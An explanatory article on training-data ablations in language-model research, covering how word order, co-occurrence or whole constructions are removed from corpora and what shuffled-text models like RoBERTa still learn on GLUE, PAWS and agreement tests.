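# Removing word order and cues from training data to test whether language models learn structure

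## What is a training-data ablation meant to show?

A language model learns from a large body of text (its training corpus) which words tend to follow or surround others, and uses this to assign probabilities to words. These models get much of grammar right, but it is hard to tell how from their answers. A training-data ablation is one way to find out. Researchers remove one kind of information from the corpus, such as word order, train a model on what remains, and compare it with a model trained on the full corpus.

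When a sentence begins "the keys to the cabinet", a good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word. The model may have identified "keys" as the subject and made the verb agree with it. But it may instead have used a simpler method, such as choosing a plural verb because a plural noun appeared earlier, or matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence. All three methods predict "are" here, so the prediction alone doesn't show which one the model used.

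Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested how well a network can do on sentences of this kind by using shortcuts. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. On Wikipedia sentences it was wrong 0.83 percent of the time. A second LSTM, given only the common nouns of each sentence in their original order, was wrong 4.2 percent of the time. The nouns were usually enough, mostly because sentences are short and the subject tends to be right next to its verb.

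The two networks' error rates diverged on sentences where the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does. Linguists call such a noun an agreement attractor. On these sentences, the full network erred in about 6 percent of cases and the noun-only network in 46 percent. With four attractors in a row, the full network erred in 17.6 percent of cases and the noun-only network in up to 84 percent, which is worse than guessing.

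The noun-only network is a small training-data ablation, and it shows what the method is for. Structure here means relations among words that depend on grammatical arrangement, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. Surface statistics are regularities that a learner can use without representing structure. These are word frequency, which words are adjacent, and which words appear in the same sentence in any order (co-occurrence). A model could score highly on ordinary text by using either structure or surface statistics.

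### How models learn, and how researchers test them

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes the two tasks used to train most of the models in these experiments. In next-word training, the model predicts the next word from the beginning of a sentence; GPT-2 is the usual small example. In masked-word training, the model predicts a blanked-out word from the rest of the sentence, as BERT and its successor RoBERTa do. Neither task uses text in which subjects or verbs are labeled. The units are often subwords, or pieces of words, so a rare word may be split into several tokens.

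GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa are all transformers, networks that can process many tokens of a sentence at once instead of one after another. They therefore have to receive the order of the tokens separately, usually through position embeddings, which are learned vectors that mark where each token stands in the sequence. A masked-word model without position embeddings treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words, so researchers can also withhold word order by removing the embeddings and leaving the text unchanged.

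Training on raw text is called pretraining. It may be followed by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on labelled examples of a particular task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The distinction matters for ablations because a model can learn in one stage what researchers withheld in the other.

To test grammar directly, researchers use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, the collection Jumelet uses, holds 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal representations to test whether a property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, can be read from them. Jumelet cautions that a property may be readable from a model's representations without affecting its predictions, a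 caveat that applies to probes throughout this literature.

Minimal pairs also have a weakness, which is that a model may prefer the correct sentence because of a shortcut. *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt, 2022) describes an example involving English questions. To form a question, English speakers move an auxiliary verb to the front, and when a sentence has two auxiliaries they have to pick the right one. "Was the string quartet he is rehearsing composed by Mozart?" moves "was" and leaves "is" in place. In 2005, Reali and Christiansen reported that very simple models, including one based only on how often one word follows another, preferred the correct questions. In 2008, Kam and colleagues changed the test sentences slightly so that one frequent word pair no longer appeared only in the correct version, and the models failed, which showed that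 the original test had been too easy. Researchers can keep repairing such tests, but each repair removes only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

### Two learners and one difference

The alternative is to control the model's training data. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, describe giving different input to learners with the same initial state and learning objective, then seeing how their behaviour has diverged by the end of training. The comparison model, called the natural model, is trained on unaltered text. It and the model trained on altered text then take the same test.

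Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, built such a comparison from about three million sentences that adults had spoken to children. They made two altered copies of the corpus, one without the original word order and one without the words that normally accompany each verb. In the second copy they swapped nouns, adjectives and adverbs for others of the same part of speech, drawn in proportion to their frequency, and left the main verb in place. One sentence looks like this in the three versions:

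| Corpus | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | you can eat your supper when it's cooked. |
| Word order removed | can when cooked eat it's your you supper. |
| Co-occurring words removed | you can eat your one when it's built. |

Both changes keep the amount of text the same, so a difference in the results cannot come from one model being trained on more text. A shuffled model is one trained on sentences like the one in the middle row.

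Other experiments remove a whole construction. Jumelet's thesis removes the one in the cabinet example, a subject with a prepositional phrase attached, like "a sketch of lights". A parser finds every sentence with such a subject in an English Wikipedia corpus, and a filter removes them all, which takes out 18.5 percent of the corpus. The model trained on the remainder then has to choose between "a sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "a sketch of lights don't appear". Its training data contains no direct evidence, meaning sentences with the construction under test, but it does contain plenty of indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the construction but could still help. In these, verbs agree with plain subjects, or prepositional phrases are attached to objects.

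To keep everything else equal, Jumelet cut every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million lines. Token counts still differed by up to 4.2 percent because some filters remove longer sentences than others. Jumelet also trained five copies of each architecture on each corpus, from different random starting points, because a single run can do well or badly by luck. The main score is the change in accuracy from the average of the natural models.

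The smallest removals target single marker words, such as the "that" introducing a relative clause. Results from Linzen and colleagues hint that these words matter. When an attractor sat inside a relative clause, their network made errors 9.9 percent of the time if the clause opened with a word like "that" and 25 percent of the time if it did not. This result compares different test sentences, whereas an ablation would remove the word from the training text and test what the model learns without it.

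Researchers can alter natural text or generate an artificial corpus from explicit rules. *From Parallels to Divergence*, a 2026 paper on action nominal constructions, compares the two approaches. Altered natural text stays close to real language, but researchers can mostly modify only structures that are already there. Artificial grammars give far more control, including over grammatical systems that no known language has. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) lists "controlled rearing" and "filtered corpus training" as other names for training-data ablation.

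### Reading the result

Researchers compare a model trained on the altered data with one trained on natural text. If only the model trained on natural text passes a test, they credit its success to the information missing from the altered data. If both models pass, that information may not have mattered much.

How to interpret a pass depends on what the researchers removed from the training data. If a model still passes a test after training on text without word order, surface statistics seem to be enough to pass it, so a pass by a model trained on unaltered text is weaker evidence that it learned structure. Removing every example of a construction has the opposite effect on the interpretation. A model that still passes cannot have memorised examples that were missing from its training data, so it must have generalised from something else in the text, which suggests it learned something closer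 to a rule.

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, argue that a model's success after an ablation is more informative than its failure. They are concerned with what models can reveal about how children learn language. Suppose a model is trained without any sentences that have three clauses nested inside one another, and it can still detect agreement errors in such sentences. Then exposure to them is not necessary, at least for a learner with the model's other advantages. If the model fails, the cause may be the missing sentences or anything else that a child has and the model lacks, such as contact with the things words refer to. A similar problem arises when the question is only about models. A model trained on shuffled text may fail on normal sentences partly because its training data contained none.

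Passing the test after an ablation also supports only a limited conclusion. Warstadt and Bowman point out that showing an inborn bias to be unnecessary does not show that it is absent, and the same applies to a model's use of structure. If a model trained on shuffled text chose "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", that would show that a learner can make this choice correctly without word order, but a model trained on natural text might still have identified the subject. Inferences from passing and from failing both need further premises, starting with the assumption that the alteration removed what it was meant to remove and nothing else.

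A deeper complication is that surface statistics can lead a learner to the rule. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) trained very small transformers (about 1.6 million parameters) on artificial sentences whose nouns were either all singular or all plural, such as "the singer by the dancer sings". Such sentences fit "agree with the subject", "agree with the nearest noun" and "agree with the first noun" equally well. The researchers varied how strongly each verb was associated with particular subjects by making the probability of a verb's *r*-th most frequent subject proportional to 1/*r*^α. At α = 0 all the permitted subjects were equally likely, and at high α a few dominated.

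The hardest test used sentences like "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", with nouns that had never appeared with that verb in training. Relying on the first noun, the nearest noun or a simple count of plurals would give the wrong verb form. The models were almost always right when α was about 1.4 and did poorly at either extreme. Hobbs and McCoy argue that when subjects are evenly spread, the model can't tell which noun belongs with the verb, and when they are very predictable, it memorises the pairs. In between, it can use co-occurrence to learn where the subject sits in the sentence, and then generalise from that. These are toy sentences with 40 nouns and 40 verbs, so the result shows only that this can happen. Still, if a model failed after co-occurrence was removed from its training data, that would not prove that a model trained on natural text was only matching words,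 because it might have needed co-occurrence to learn the rule.

### Changing the training text or changing the test

Around 2020, several groups scrambled the sentences that already trained models had to judge, which takes much less computation than training a new model on altered text. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) review these studies in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. On tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the models often kept a high accuracy on scrambled input, but they had all learned from text in normal order. Sinha and colleagues then shuffled the pretraining corpus itself.

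Scrambling the input to a trained model at test time shows whether its answer depends on the order of the words. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring order, or it may have learned enough English to reconstruct the original phrase from "cabinet the to keys". If the answer changes, the model may have been using order, or the unusual input may have disrupted its processing. Shuffling the training text instead shows whether a model needs ordered sentences to acquire the ability at all. This is only indirect evidence about how a model trained on normal text works, because the two are separate networks trained on different data.

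Scrambling a test set requires no training, but changing the training data means pretraining new models, which takes so much computation that most of these experiments use small ones. Sinha and colleagues needed three pretraining runs for each version of the corpus, and each run of their 125-million-parameter model took up to three days on 64 graphics processors.

### Older versions of the idea

Models of meaning that ignored word order were in use well before transformers. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, proposed latent semantic analysis as a theory of how people learn so many words from so little information. The method counts how often each word occurs in each passage of a large collection, ignoring word order, then compresses the table of counts so that words from similar passages get similar representations. *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without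 Using Word Order?*, a study from the same period, used such a model to judge short student essays on scientific topics and found surprisingly little difference between its judgments and those of human judges.

Meanwhile, psychologists were withholding cues from people. In *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998) asked undergraduates to guess which common verb a mother had used while playing with her small child. Students who saw only silent video of the scene guessed 7.7 percent of the verbs correctly. Those who saw only the nouns from the mother's sentences, listed alphabetically to hide the grammar, got 16.5 percent. A third group read the sentences in their original order, with nonsense words replacing every noun and verb, and got 51.7 percent. Students given the video, the real nouns and the sentence structure together got 90.4 percent. Sentence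 structure helped most with mental verbs such as "think" and "want", which students identified from the nonsense sentences 90 percent of the time.

The alphabetical list and the nonsense sentence closely resemble the two altered corpora in the table above. But the students already spoke English, so Gillette and colleagues had changed what people saw at the test, not what they had learned from. Zhu and colleagues start from this limitation. The direct way to find out what a learner needs is to remove it during learning, which researchers can't do with a child.

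## How is word order removed from a training corpus?

Researchers can remove word order from a training corpus in several ways, most of which also change something else. The table shows what each one does to "the old dog chased my cat". For procedures that involve chance, it shows one possible output.

| Procedure | Result | What a learner can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle single words | cat my the dog old chased | Word frequency, co-occurrence |
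| Shuffle blocks of two | old dog my cat the chased | The same, plus some neighbouring pairs |
| Shuffle blocks of three | old dog chased cat the my | The same, plus some runs of three |
| Shuffle blocks of four | old dog chased my cat the | Nearly everything, in a sentence this short |
| Shuffle, keeping noun phrases whole | chased my cat the old dog | Co-occurrence, the inside of each noun phrase |
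| Sample words by frequency | was the in river she of | Word frequency |
| Sort alphabetically | cat chased dog my old the | Word frequency, co-occurrence |
| Remove position embeddings | (text unaltered) | Word frequency, co-occurrence, if the model predicts masked words |

### Shuffling single words

Sinha and colleagues wrote a program, which Zhu and colleagues later reused, that splits a sentence into words and reshuffles them until no word is in its original position. It makes one shuffled version of each sentence, so the corpus stays the same size. A reader of "cat my the dog old chased" can tell that the sentence involves a dog, a cat and chasing, but not who chased whom or which animal was old.

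Sinha and colleagues say that an *N*-word sentence has (*N* − 1)! permitted arrangements. Their pseudocode permits more, because it rejects an arrangement only if some word has kept its place. For *N* different words, the number of arrangements that move every word is *N*!/*e*, rounded to the nearest whole number (*e* is about 2.718). The pseudocode therefore permits 265 arrangements of six words, compared with 120 by the paper's formula, and 1,334,961 arrangements of ten words, compared with 362,880.

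The formula (*N* − 1)! counts only the shuffles in which all the words trade places in one closed loop. One of the paper's samples falls outside this class. The program turned "All species of 'Datura' are poisonous, especially their seeds and flowers" into "seeds and species of poisonous, 'Datura' their are All flowers. especially", where the first and ninth words, "All" and "seeds", swap only with each other. The error in the formula doesn't affect the corpus, which the program produced. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) gives the same rule as the pseudocode, that every token moves to a new position.

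The Datura sentence also shows that shuffling leaves traces of the original order. "Species of" and "seeds and" are still together. In a plain random shuffle of a sentence with *N* words, each pair of neighbouring words has a 1 in *N* chance of ending up side by side in the right order. There are *N* − 1 such pairs, so on average about one pair per sentence stays together. "All" has also kept its capital letter and "flowers" its full stop, which mark the first and last words of the original.

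Studies also differ in whether they shuffle words or subwords. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words, so the subwords of a rare word stayed together. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) shuffled the subwords themselves. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", and their shuffle scatters the three pieces across the sentence. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) object that this breaks up both words and word order. They shuffled whole words, after removing capitals and punctuation so that neither would reveal the original positions.

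### Keeping some of the order

Sinha and colleagues extended their program to shuffle blocks of two, three or four words. It picks a random starting point, joins the next few words into one unit, and repeats this with the remaining words until no full block will fit. Then it shuffles the units so that none keeps its place. In the table's two-word example, it joined "old dog" and "my cat" and left "the" and "chased" as single words. The program ignores grammar when it forms blocks, so it could just as easily have joined "dog chased".

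Shuffling a short sentence in blocks of four words hardly disturbs its order. In the paper's six-word example, one block and two leftover words make three units. (The paper's formula for the shortened length, *N* − (*n* + 1), would give one; it should be *N* − *n* + 1.) Only two arrangements of three units leave none in place. One moves the first unit to the end, and the other moves the last unit to the front. Both keep four of the sentence's five neighbouring word pairs intact.

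Sinha and colleagues measured the overlap between shuffled and original text in a sample of a million sentences using BLEU, a score of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. With BLEU computed on word pairs, shuffling single words gave a score of 0.49 and shuffling four-word blocks gave 0.81. With BLEU computed on runs of up to four words, the scores were 0.04 and 0.55.

*Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021), a study of already trained models, makes blocks in a simpler way. It cuts the sentence from left to right, giving "the old", "dog chased" and "my cat", and any words left over at the end form a shorter block. This puts every word in a block of predictable size, whereas random starting points leave some words on their own.

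The blocks can also be grammatical phrases. In one version of their corpus, Zhu and colleagues used a parser to find simple noun phrases and shuffled each as if it were one word. "The old dog", "chased" and "my cat" are then three units, and the sentence might become "chased my cat the old dog" or "my cat the old dog chased". A single shuffled sentence still shows that the verb comes with two noun phrases, though not which animal is the subject. Zhu and colleagues wanted to preserve the number of noun phrases because it is a cue to what a verb means. For example, "chase" takes two and "sleep" takes one. They note that longer noun phrases may be rare in speech to children, in which case this corpus would differ little from one with every word shuffled.

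Other procedures limit how far a word can move. Kallini and colleagues cut sentences into windows of three, five or ten tokens and reordered each window separately. With windows of three, the example could become "dog the old cat chased my". They also made a corpus that puts every other token first and the rest after, as in "the dog my old chased cat". This keeps the order within each half but separates all the words that were next to each other. In a third corpus, they inserted a marker at a random point and reversed everything after it.

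Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, estimated how much grammar remains after such changes. They altered sentences from transcribed speech, which averaged about 12 words, and ran a parser on the results. They then checked how many of the links it found, such as "dog" as the subject of "chased", matched links in the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.18 after a full shuffle, 0.36 after shuffling in windows of three, and 0.48 after reversing the text from a random point. A parser will find some links in any string of English words, so even a match of 0.18 doesn't show that a learner could tell the right links from the wrong ones.

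### Removing co-occurrence as well

All these shuffles keep each sentence's words together. To test what a model can do without that, Sinha and colleagues built a corpus of the same size by drawing words at random according to their frequency in the original. "Dog" is as common as before, but it appears near "chased" only by chance. The researchers drew names such as "New York" as single units, so the word order inside them survived.

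They made two variations on this corpus. In the harsher one, they drew every word with equal probability, which also removes differences in word frequency. In the milder one, they joined sentences into passages of up to 512 tokens and shuffled the words within each one. The words "dog" and "cat" may then end up in different sentences, but they stay in the same passage about pets.

### Fixed orders

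Madasu and Srivastava (2022), in *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, trained some models on sentences with their words sorted alphabetically and others on random shuffles. Sorting "the old dog chased my cat" gives "cat chased dog my old the", and so does sorting "my old cat chased the dog". Six other sentences of the same shape also give that string, since either animal can be the subject, either can be "my" animal, and either can be old. No one could tell from the sorted string which of the eight sentences it came from.

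In sorted text, each word comes later in the alphabet than the one before, a regularity that English lacks. A model can learn this and use it to predict words, so its success at predicting sorted text is weak evidence of what it has learned about English.

Changing the word order of a corpus can also preserve the information about subjects and objects, if the new order is fixed. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024) used a parser to find the subject, verb and object in short stretches of Wikipedia and put them in each of the six possible orders. With the subject first and the verb last, "the old dog chased my cat" becomes "the old dog my cat chased". English speakers find that odd, but in a corpus where the subject always comes first, the order identifies the chaser at least as reliably as English does.

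### Removing position embeddings

Sinha and colleagues also tried keeping the text in its original order and removing RoBERTa's position embeddings, which removes somewhat more information than shuffling does. Without positions, the model can't put the subwords of a rare word in order. It may also be unable to identify which words share a sentence, because RoBERTa typically trains on stretches of up to 512 tokens, which can hold many sentences.

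Removing position embeddings removes word order only from models that predict masked words. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, removed the embeddings from next-word models and found that a probe could still predict each token's position from the middle layers. They attribute this to the fact that each token in a next-word model can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The fifth token has four before it, for example, so a model that can estimate the number of earlier tokens can roughly estimate a token's position. In a masked-word model, every token can draw on every other, so the number of available tokens is the same at every position.

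*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes another way that next-word models can represent word order without position embeddings. In these models, the internal representations of nearby tokens are more alike than those of distant ones, and this can happen even before training. A GPT-style model without position embeddings therefore still has access to word order, so researchers who want to withhold that information have to change the text.

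### Random and deterministic shuffles

A random shuffle draws a new arrangement for every sentence, while a deterministic shuffle uses the same arrangement for all sentences of the same length. Suppose the rule for six-word sentences is to take the sixth word, then the fifth, first, third, second and fourth. "The old dog chased my cat" becomes "cat my the dog old chased", which is also the result in the table for single-word shuffling, and "a small bird watched our garden" becomes "garden our a bird small watched". You can't tell from one sentence which kind of shuffle produced it, but across a corpus the two are very different because only the deterministic shuffle consistently repeats the same arrangement for each sentence length.

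The difference can be measured precisely with entropy, which is how unpredictable a text is, in bits, even to the best possible predictor. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. There are *n*! ways to order *n* different words, and picking one adds log₂(*n*!) bits if all are equally likely. For a ten-word sentence, that is log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8 bits. No learner can predict these bits, however long it trains, because they come from a random number generator.

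This figure is an upper limit. Shuffling also removes some unpredictability, because the text no longer shows which of several possible sentences the words came from:

added entropy = log₂(*n*!) − H(original sentence | shuffled sentence)

The last term is the uncertainty about the original that remains for someone who sees only the shuffled words. For the six-word example, log₂(720) is about 9.5 bits. If the eight dog-and-cat sentences were equally likely and the only candidates, the last term would be 3 bits and the shuffle would add 6.5. For most sentences the last term is probably smaller, since few sets of words make eight sensible sentences. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) similarly concludes from experiments with GPT-2 that an unordered set of tokens carries almost as much information as the ordered sequence. Repeated words also lower the limit, because swapping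 one "the" with another doesn't change the sentence. Sinha and colleagues' rule that no word may keep its place lowers it by about another 1.4 bits.

Random shuffling makes text less predictable, so a model trained on shuffled English will predict it worse than a model trained on ordinary English predicts ordinary English, even if it learns everything there is to learn. A deterministic shuffle avoids this problem because it can be reversed. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* that any reversible change to a language leaves its total entropy the same. If the change also preserves sentence length, the average uncertainty about the next word, given the preceding words, stays the same as well. For example, if every six-word sentence is reordered in the same way, anyone who knows the rule can recover the original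 by reading the third, fifth, fourth, sixth, second and first words in that order.

A deterministic shuffle adds only its list of rules, which gives one arrangement for each sentence length. For lengths up to 80 words, the list takes about 13,800 bits, or less than two kilobytes. Randomly shuffling 650,000 sentences of 24 words each would add up to about six megabytes.

In principle, then, a deterministic shuffle removes no information, but it makes the information harder to use. The model has to learn a separate rule for each sentence length, and Mayer Martins and colleagues add that a model reading from left to right can't determine the length, and therefore the rule, until the sentence ends. The shuffle also breaks up the short-range patterns that make the next word easy to predict from the last few, which affects how well models learn the text.

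Sinha and colleagues' program shuffled every sentence using the same seed, a number that fixes the sequence of "random" choices. Sentences of equal length were therefore reordered in the same way, except where a repeated word made the program try again. Because a model might learn to undo this reordering, they trained another model on a corpus with varied seeds as a check.

### From natural order to reversal

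Windows, blocks and full shuffles are hard to place on one scale. Mayer Martins and colleagues replaced them with a single adjustable quantity, θ, using a formula that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957. It gives each possible arrangement π of a sentence a probability:

P(π) = exp(−θ · *d*(π, π₀)) / Z(θ)

Here π₀ is the original order, and *d* is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring words needed to restore it. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(−θ · *d*) over all arrangements, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three words there are six arrangements, and Z(θ) = 1 + 2*e*^(−θ) + 2*e*^(−2θ) + *e*^(−3θ). At θ = 1 this is about 2.06, so the original order has a probability of 1/2.06, or 49 percent.

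| Arrangement | Swaps needed | θ = 1 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs chase cats | 0 | 49% | 17% | 2% |
| chase dogs cats | 1 | 18% | 17% | 7% |
| dogs cats chase | 1 | 18% | 17% | 7% |
| chase cats dogs | 2 | 7% | 17% | 18% |
| cats dogs chase | 2 | 7% | 17% | 18% |
| cats chase dogs | 3 | 2% | 17% | 49% |

When θ is positive, each extra swap makes an arrangement less likely, so words tend to stay near their original places. When θ = 0, every arrangement is equally likely. When θ is negative, arrangements farther from the original are more likely, and the exact reverse, which is the farthest, is the most likely.

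Longer sentences allow more swaps. At θ = 1, restoring the six-word example would take 2.3 swaps on average, out of a possible 15, and restoring a twenty-word sentence would take about 10 out of 190. Mayer Martins and colleagues varied θ from 9 to −9. At 9, even an 80-word sentence has about a 99 percent chance of staying unchanged. At −9, "the old dog chased my cat" almost certainly becomes "cat my chased dog old the".

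For each length from 1 to 80 words, they drew one arrangement from the formula and applied it to every sentence of that length, so the shuffle is deterministic at every value of θ, including zero. The amount of disruption therefore depends partly on chance, especially for short sentences. At θ = 0, there is a one-in-six chance that all the three-word sentences in a corpus keep their original order. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds for each of 28 values of θ in ten European languages, for a total of 1,400 models.

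## How well do models do after training on shuffled sentences?

Models trained on shuffled sentences do almost as well on many standard language tasks as models trained on normal text, provided they are trained on some ordinary text at the end. Sinha and colleagues found this in 2021 by pretraining RoBERTa-base on 16 gigabytes of books and English Wikipedia, once in normal order and once for each of four shuffles, which reordered single words or blocks of two, three or four words. Their three baselines were a model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, one trained on normal text without position embeddings, and one with no pretraining.

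All the models were then fine-tuned on eight tasks, with sentences in normal order. Seven of the tasks came from GLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tests. In these, a model decides, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, whether a sentence answers a question, whether two questions are duplicates, or whether a film review is positive. The eighth, PAWS, was designed to test word order. The model decides whether two sentences that share nearly all their words, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", mean the same thing.

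The table gives accuracy in percent on five of the tasks. It includes an extra model trained on text shuffled within passages of up to 512 tokens.

| Pretraining | Does one sentence follow? | Does it answer the question? | Duplicate questions | Film reviews | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Blocks of four shuffled | 83.8 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
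| Single words shuffled | 82.6 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| Words shuffled within passages | 77.6 | 85.0 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 77.3 |
| Words sampled by frequency | 71.9 | 66.9 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 58.6 |
| No position embeddings | 63.4 | 77.6 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 57.2 |
| None | 65.7 | 62.2 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 56.6 |

The fully shuffled model scored 3.3 points below the model trained on natural text on average, and the model trained on shuffled blocks of four words scored 1.3 below. The frequency-sampled model was 18 points behind. Most of what pretraining contributes to these tasks therefore seems to come from learning which words appear together, and it helps if those words appear in the same sentence, not just the same passage.

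Raw accuracy understates the harm from shuffling, because even the network without pretraining reaches 82 percent on film reviews. Pretraining on normal text adds 11.8 points and pretraining on shuffled text adds 8.4, so shuffling removes more than a quarter of the benefit. It removes 13 percent of the benefit on PAWS and only 2.5 percent on duplicate questions. Sinha and colleagues define a relative gap that subtracts chance performance from the score before dividing by it, but their published figures match division by the full score. They report a gap of 5.1 percent for PAWS, but their formula gives 10.8 percent if chance is 50 percent.

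CoLA, one of the GLUE tasks, tests grammar directly by having the model judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. Scores are correlations with human judgments, multiplied by 100, so zero means no relation. The model trained on natural text averaged 52 and the one trained on fully shuffled text averaged 31, but results varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 21 and 10) that the difference is hard to interpret.

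The program shuffled all sentences of the same length in the same way, so a model might have learned to undo the shuffling. The replacement model, trained on sentences shuffled with varied seeds, scored within half a point of the first model on six of the eight tasks. It did better on the other two, with 92.0 on PAWS and 50 on CoLA, so the good results don't seem to depend on the fixed arrangement. It's unclear how strict this check was, because the paper describes the variation both as a new seed for every sentence and as a new seed for each fifth of the corpus. The second would leave only five arrangements for each sentence length.

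### Learning word order during fine-tuning

The shuffled model's score of 89.7 on PAWS needs explaining, because an unordered list of words doesn't show who chased whom. Either PAWS can be solved without word order, or the model learned to use order during fine-tuning. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning examples, so the model never trained on ordered sentences.

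| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Test | Does one sentence follow? | Does it answer the question? | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal | 86.1 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| Normal | Shuffled | Normal | 83.0 | 89.3 | 72.0 |
| Shuffled | Normal | Normal | 82.6 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Normal | 79.9 | 87.8 | 73.3 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Shuffled | 79.8 | 88.2 | 63.2 |

On PAWS, shuffling the fine-tuning examples lowered the shuffled model's score by 16 points and the natural model's by 22. Both models had learned much of what they needed about word order from those examples. Sinha and colleagues cite work by Yu and Ettinger suggesting that PAWS contains a shortcut, based on the distance between swapped words, that may inflate scores.

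The other two tasks in the table hardly need word order. The model in the last row had no ordered sentences in pretraining, fine-tuning or testing, yet scored 79.8 percent at judging whether one sentence follows from another, about 6 points below the model that had ordered sentences at all three stages. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on ordered sentences has learned structure.

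On a smaller set of questions about whether one text follows from another, fine-tuning on shuffled sentences lowered the natural model's score from 73.6 to 57.9 percent, but the shuffled model's only from 68.5 to 65.7. On CoLA, the natural model's score fell to zero, while the shuffled model still scored 25. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the natural model represents shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so what it learns from one doesn't carry over to the other. If so, a drop in score after a change of word order can result from unfamiliar input as well as missing information.

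Natural pretraining also lets the model learn from fewer examples, an advantage that final scores don't show. The researchers divided each task's data into nine blocks of increasing size, the smallest with 64 examples and the largest with up to 10,000. They measured how many bits were needed to encode the labels in one block using a model trained on the others. Fewer bits mean the model learned the task more easily. The model pretrained on natural text always needed the fewest bits, and its advantage was largest on the tasks that depend most on word order. On PAWS, the advantage was largest at the start of fine-tuning and shrank with more examples.

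### Trained probes and direct tests

Fine-tuning makes it hard to tell where an ability came from, so Sinha and colleagues also tested the models before fine-tuning. The models trained on shuffled sentences scored well with trained probes but poorly on direct tests of word probabilities.

Their main probe had to parse sentences by finding the word that each word depends on. In "the old dog chased my cat", "old" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "chased". The probe was either linear or a small neural network, trained on 12,543 parsed sentences of web text or 39,832 from newspapers. In the direct tests, the researchers blanked out a word, usually a verb, and checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one, which would happen half the time by chance.

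| Test | Natural | Fully shuffled | Frequency-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing web text, linear probe | 66.3 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| Parsing web text, neural probe | 80.4 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Parsing newspapers, linear probe | 66.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| Parsing newspapers, neural probe | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Number of the subject, probe | 85.1 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped, probe | 81.8 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
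| Agreement in Wikipedia sentences, direct | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Constructed minimal pairs, direct | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |
| Agreement in nonsense sentences, direct | 68.7 | 68.1 | 60.9 |

The frequency-sampled model scored higher than the fully shuffled one on parsing, although its training text contained no information about which English words go together, apart from names kept whole. The difference may be noise, since scores varied widely between runs, but even a tie would be strange if the probe were measuring what the models had learned about grammar. More likely, the probe learned much of the task itself. For example, it could learn that "the" usually depends on a noun to its right from just the identity and position of each word, which any of these networks could supply.

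When Sinha and colleagues replaced the probe with a much stronger parser, the model trained on fully shuffled data scored 91.2 percent on web text, and the model trained on natural word order scored 90.9 percent. They attribute the similar scores to the parser doing most of the learning.

Probes revealed a large gap between the natural and shuffled models when the task clearly depended on English word order. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the shuffled model did barely better than the frequency-sampled one. It was much easier to predict from the shuffled model whether the subject was singular or plural, probably because the form of the nouns provides most of this information. Both tasks belong to a suite of ten probing tasks, three of which are described as syntactic, and the natural model came first in two of those three.

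The gap was clearest in direct tests of agreement. On the Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues, which contain attractors, the natural model scored 91.2 percent and the fully shuffled one 59.0 percent. The model trained with blocks of four kept together scored only 66.9 percent, although it had come within 0.2 points of the natural model on PAWS after fine-tuning.

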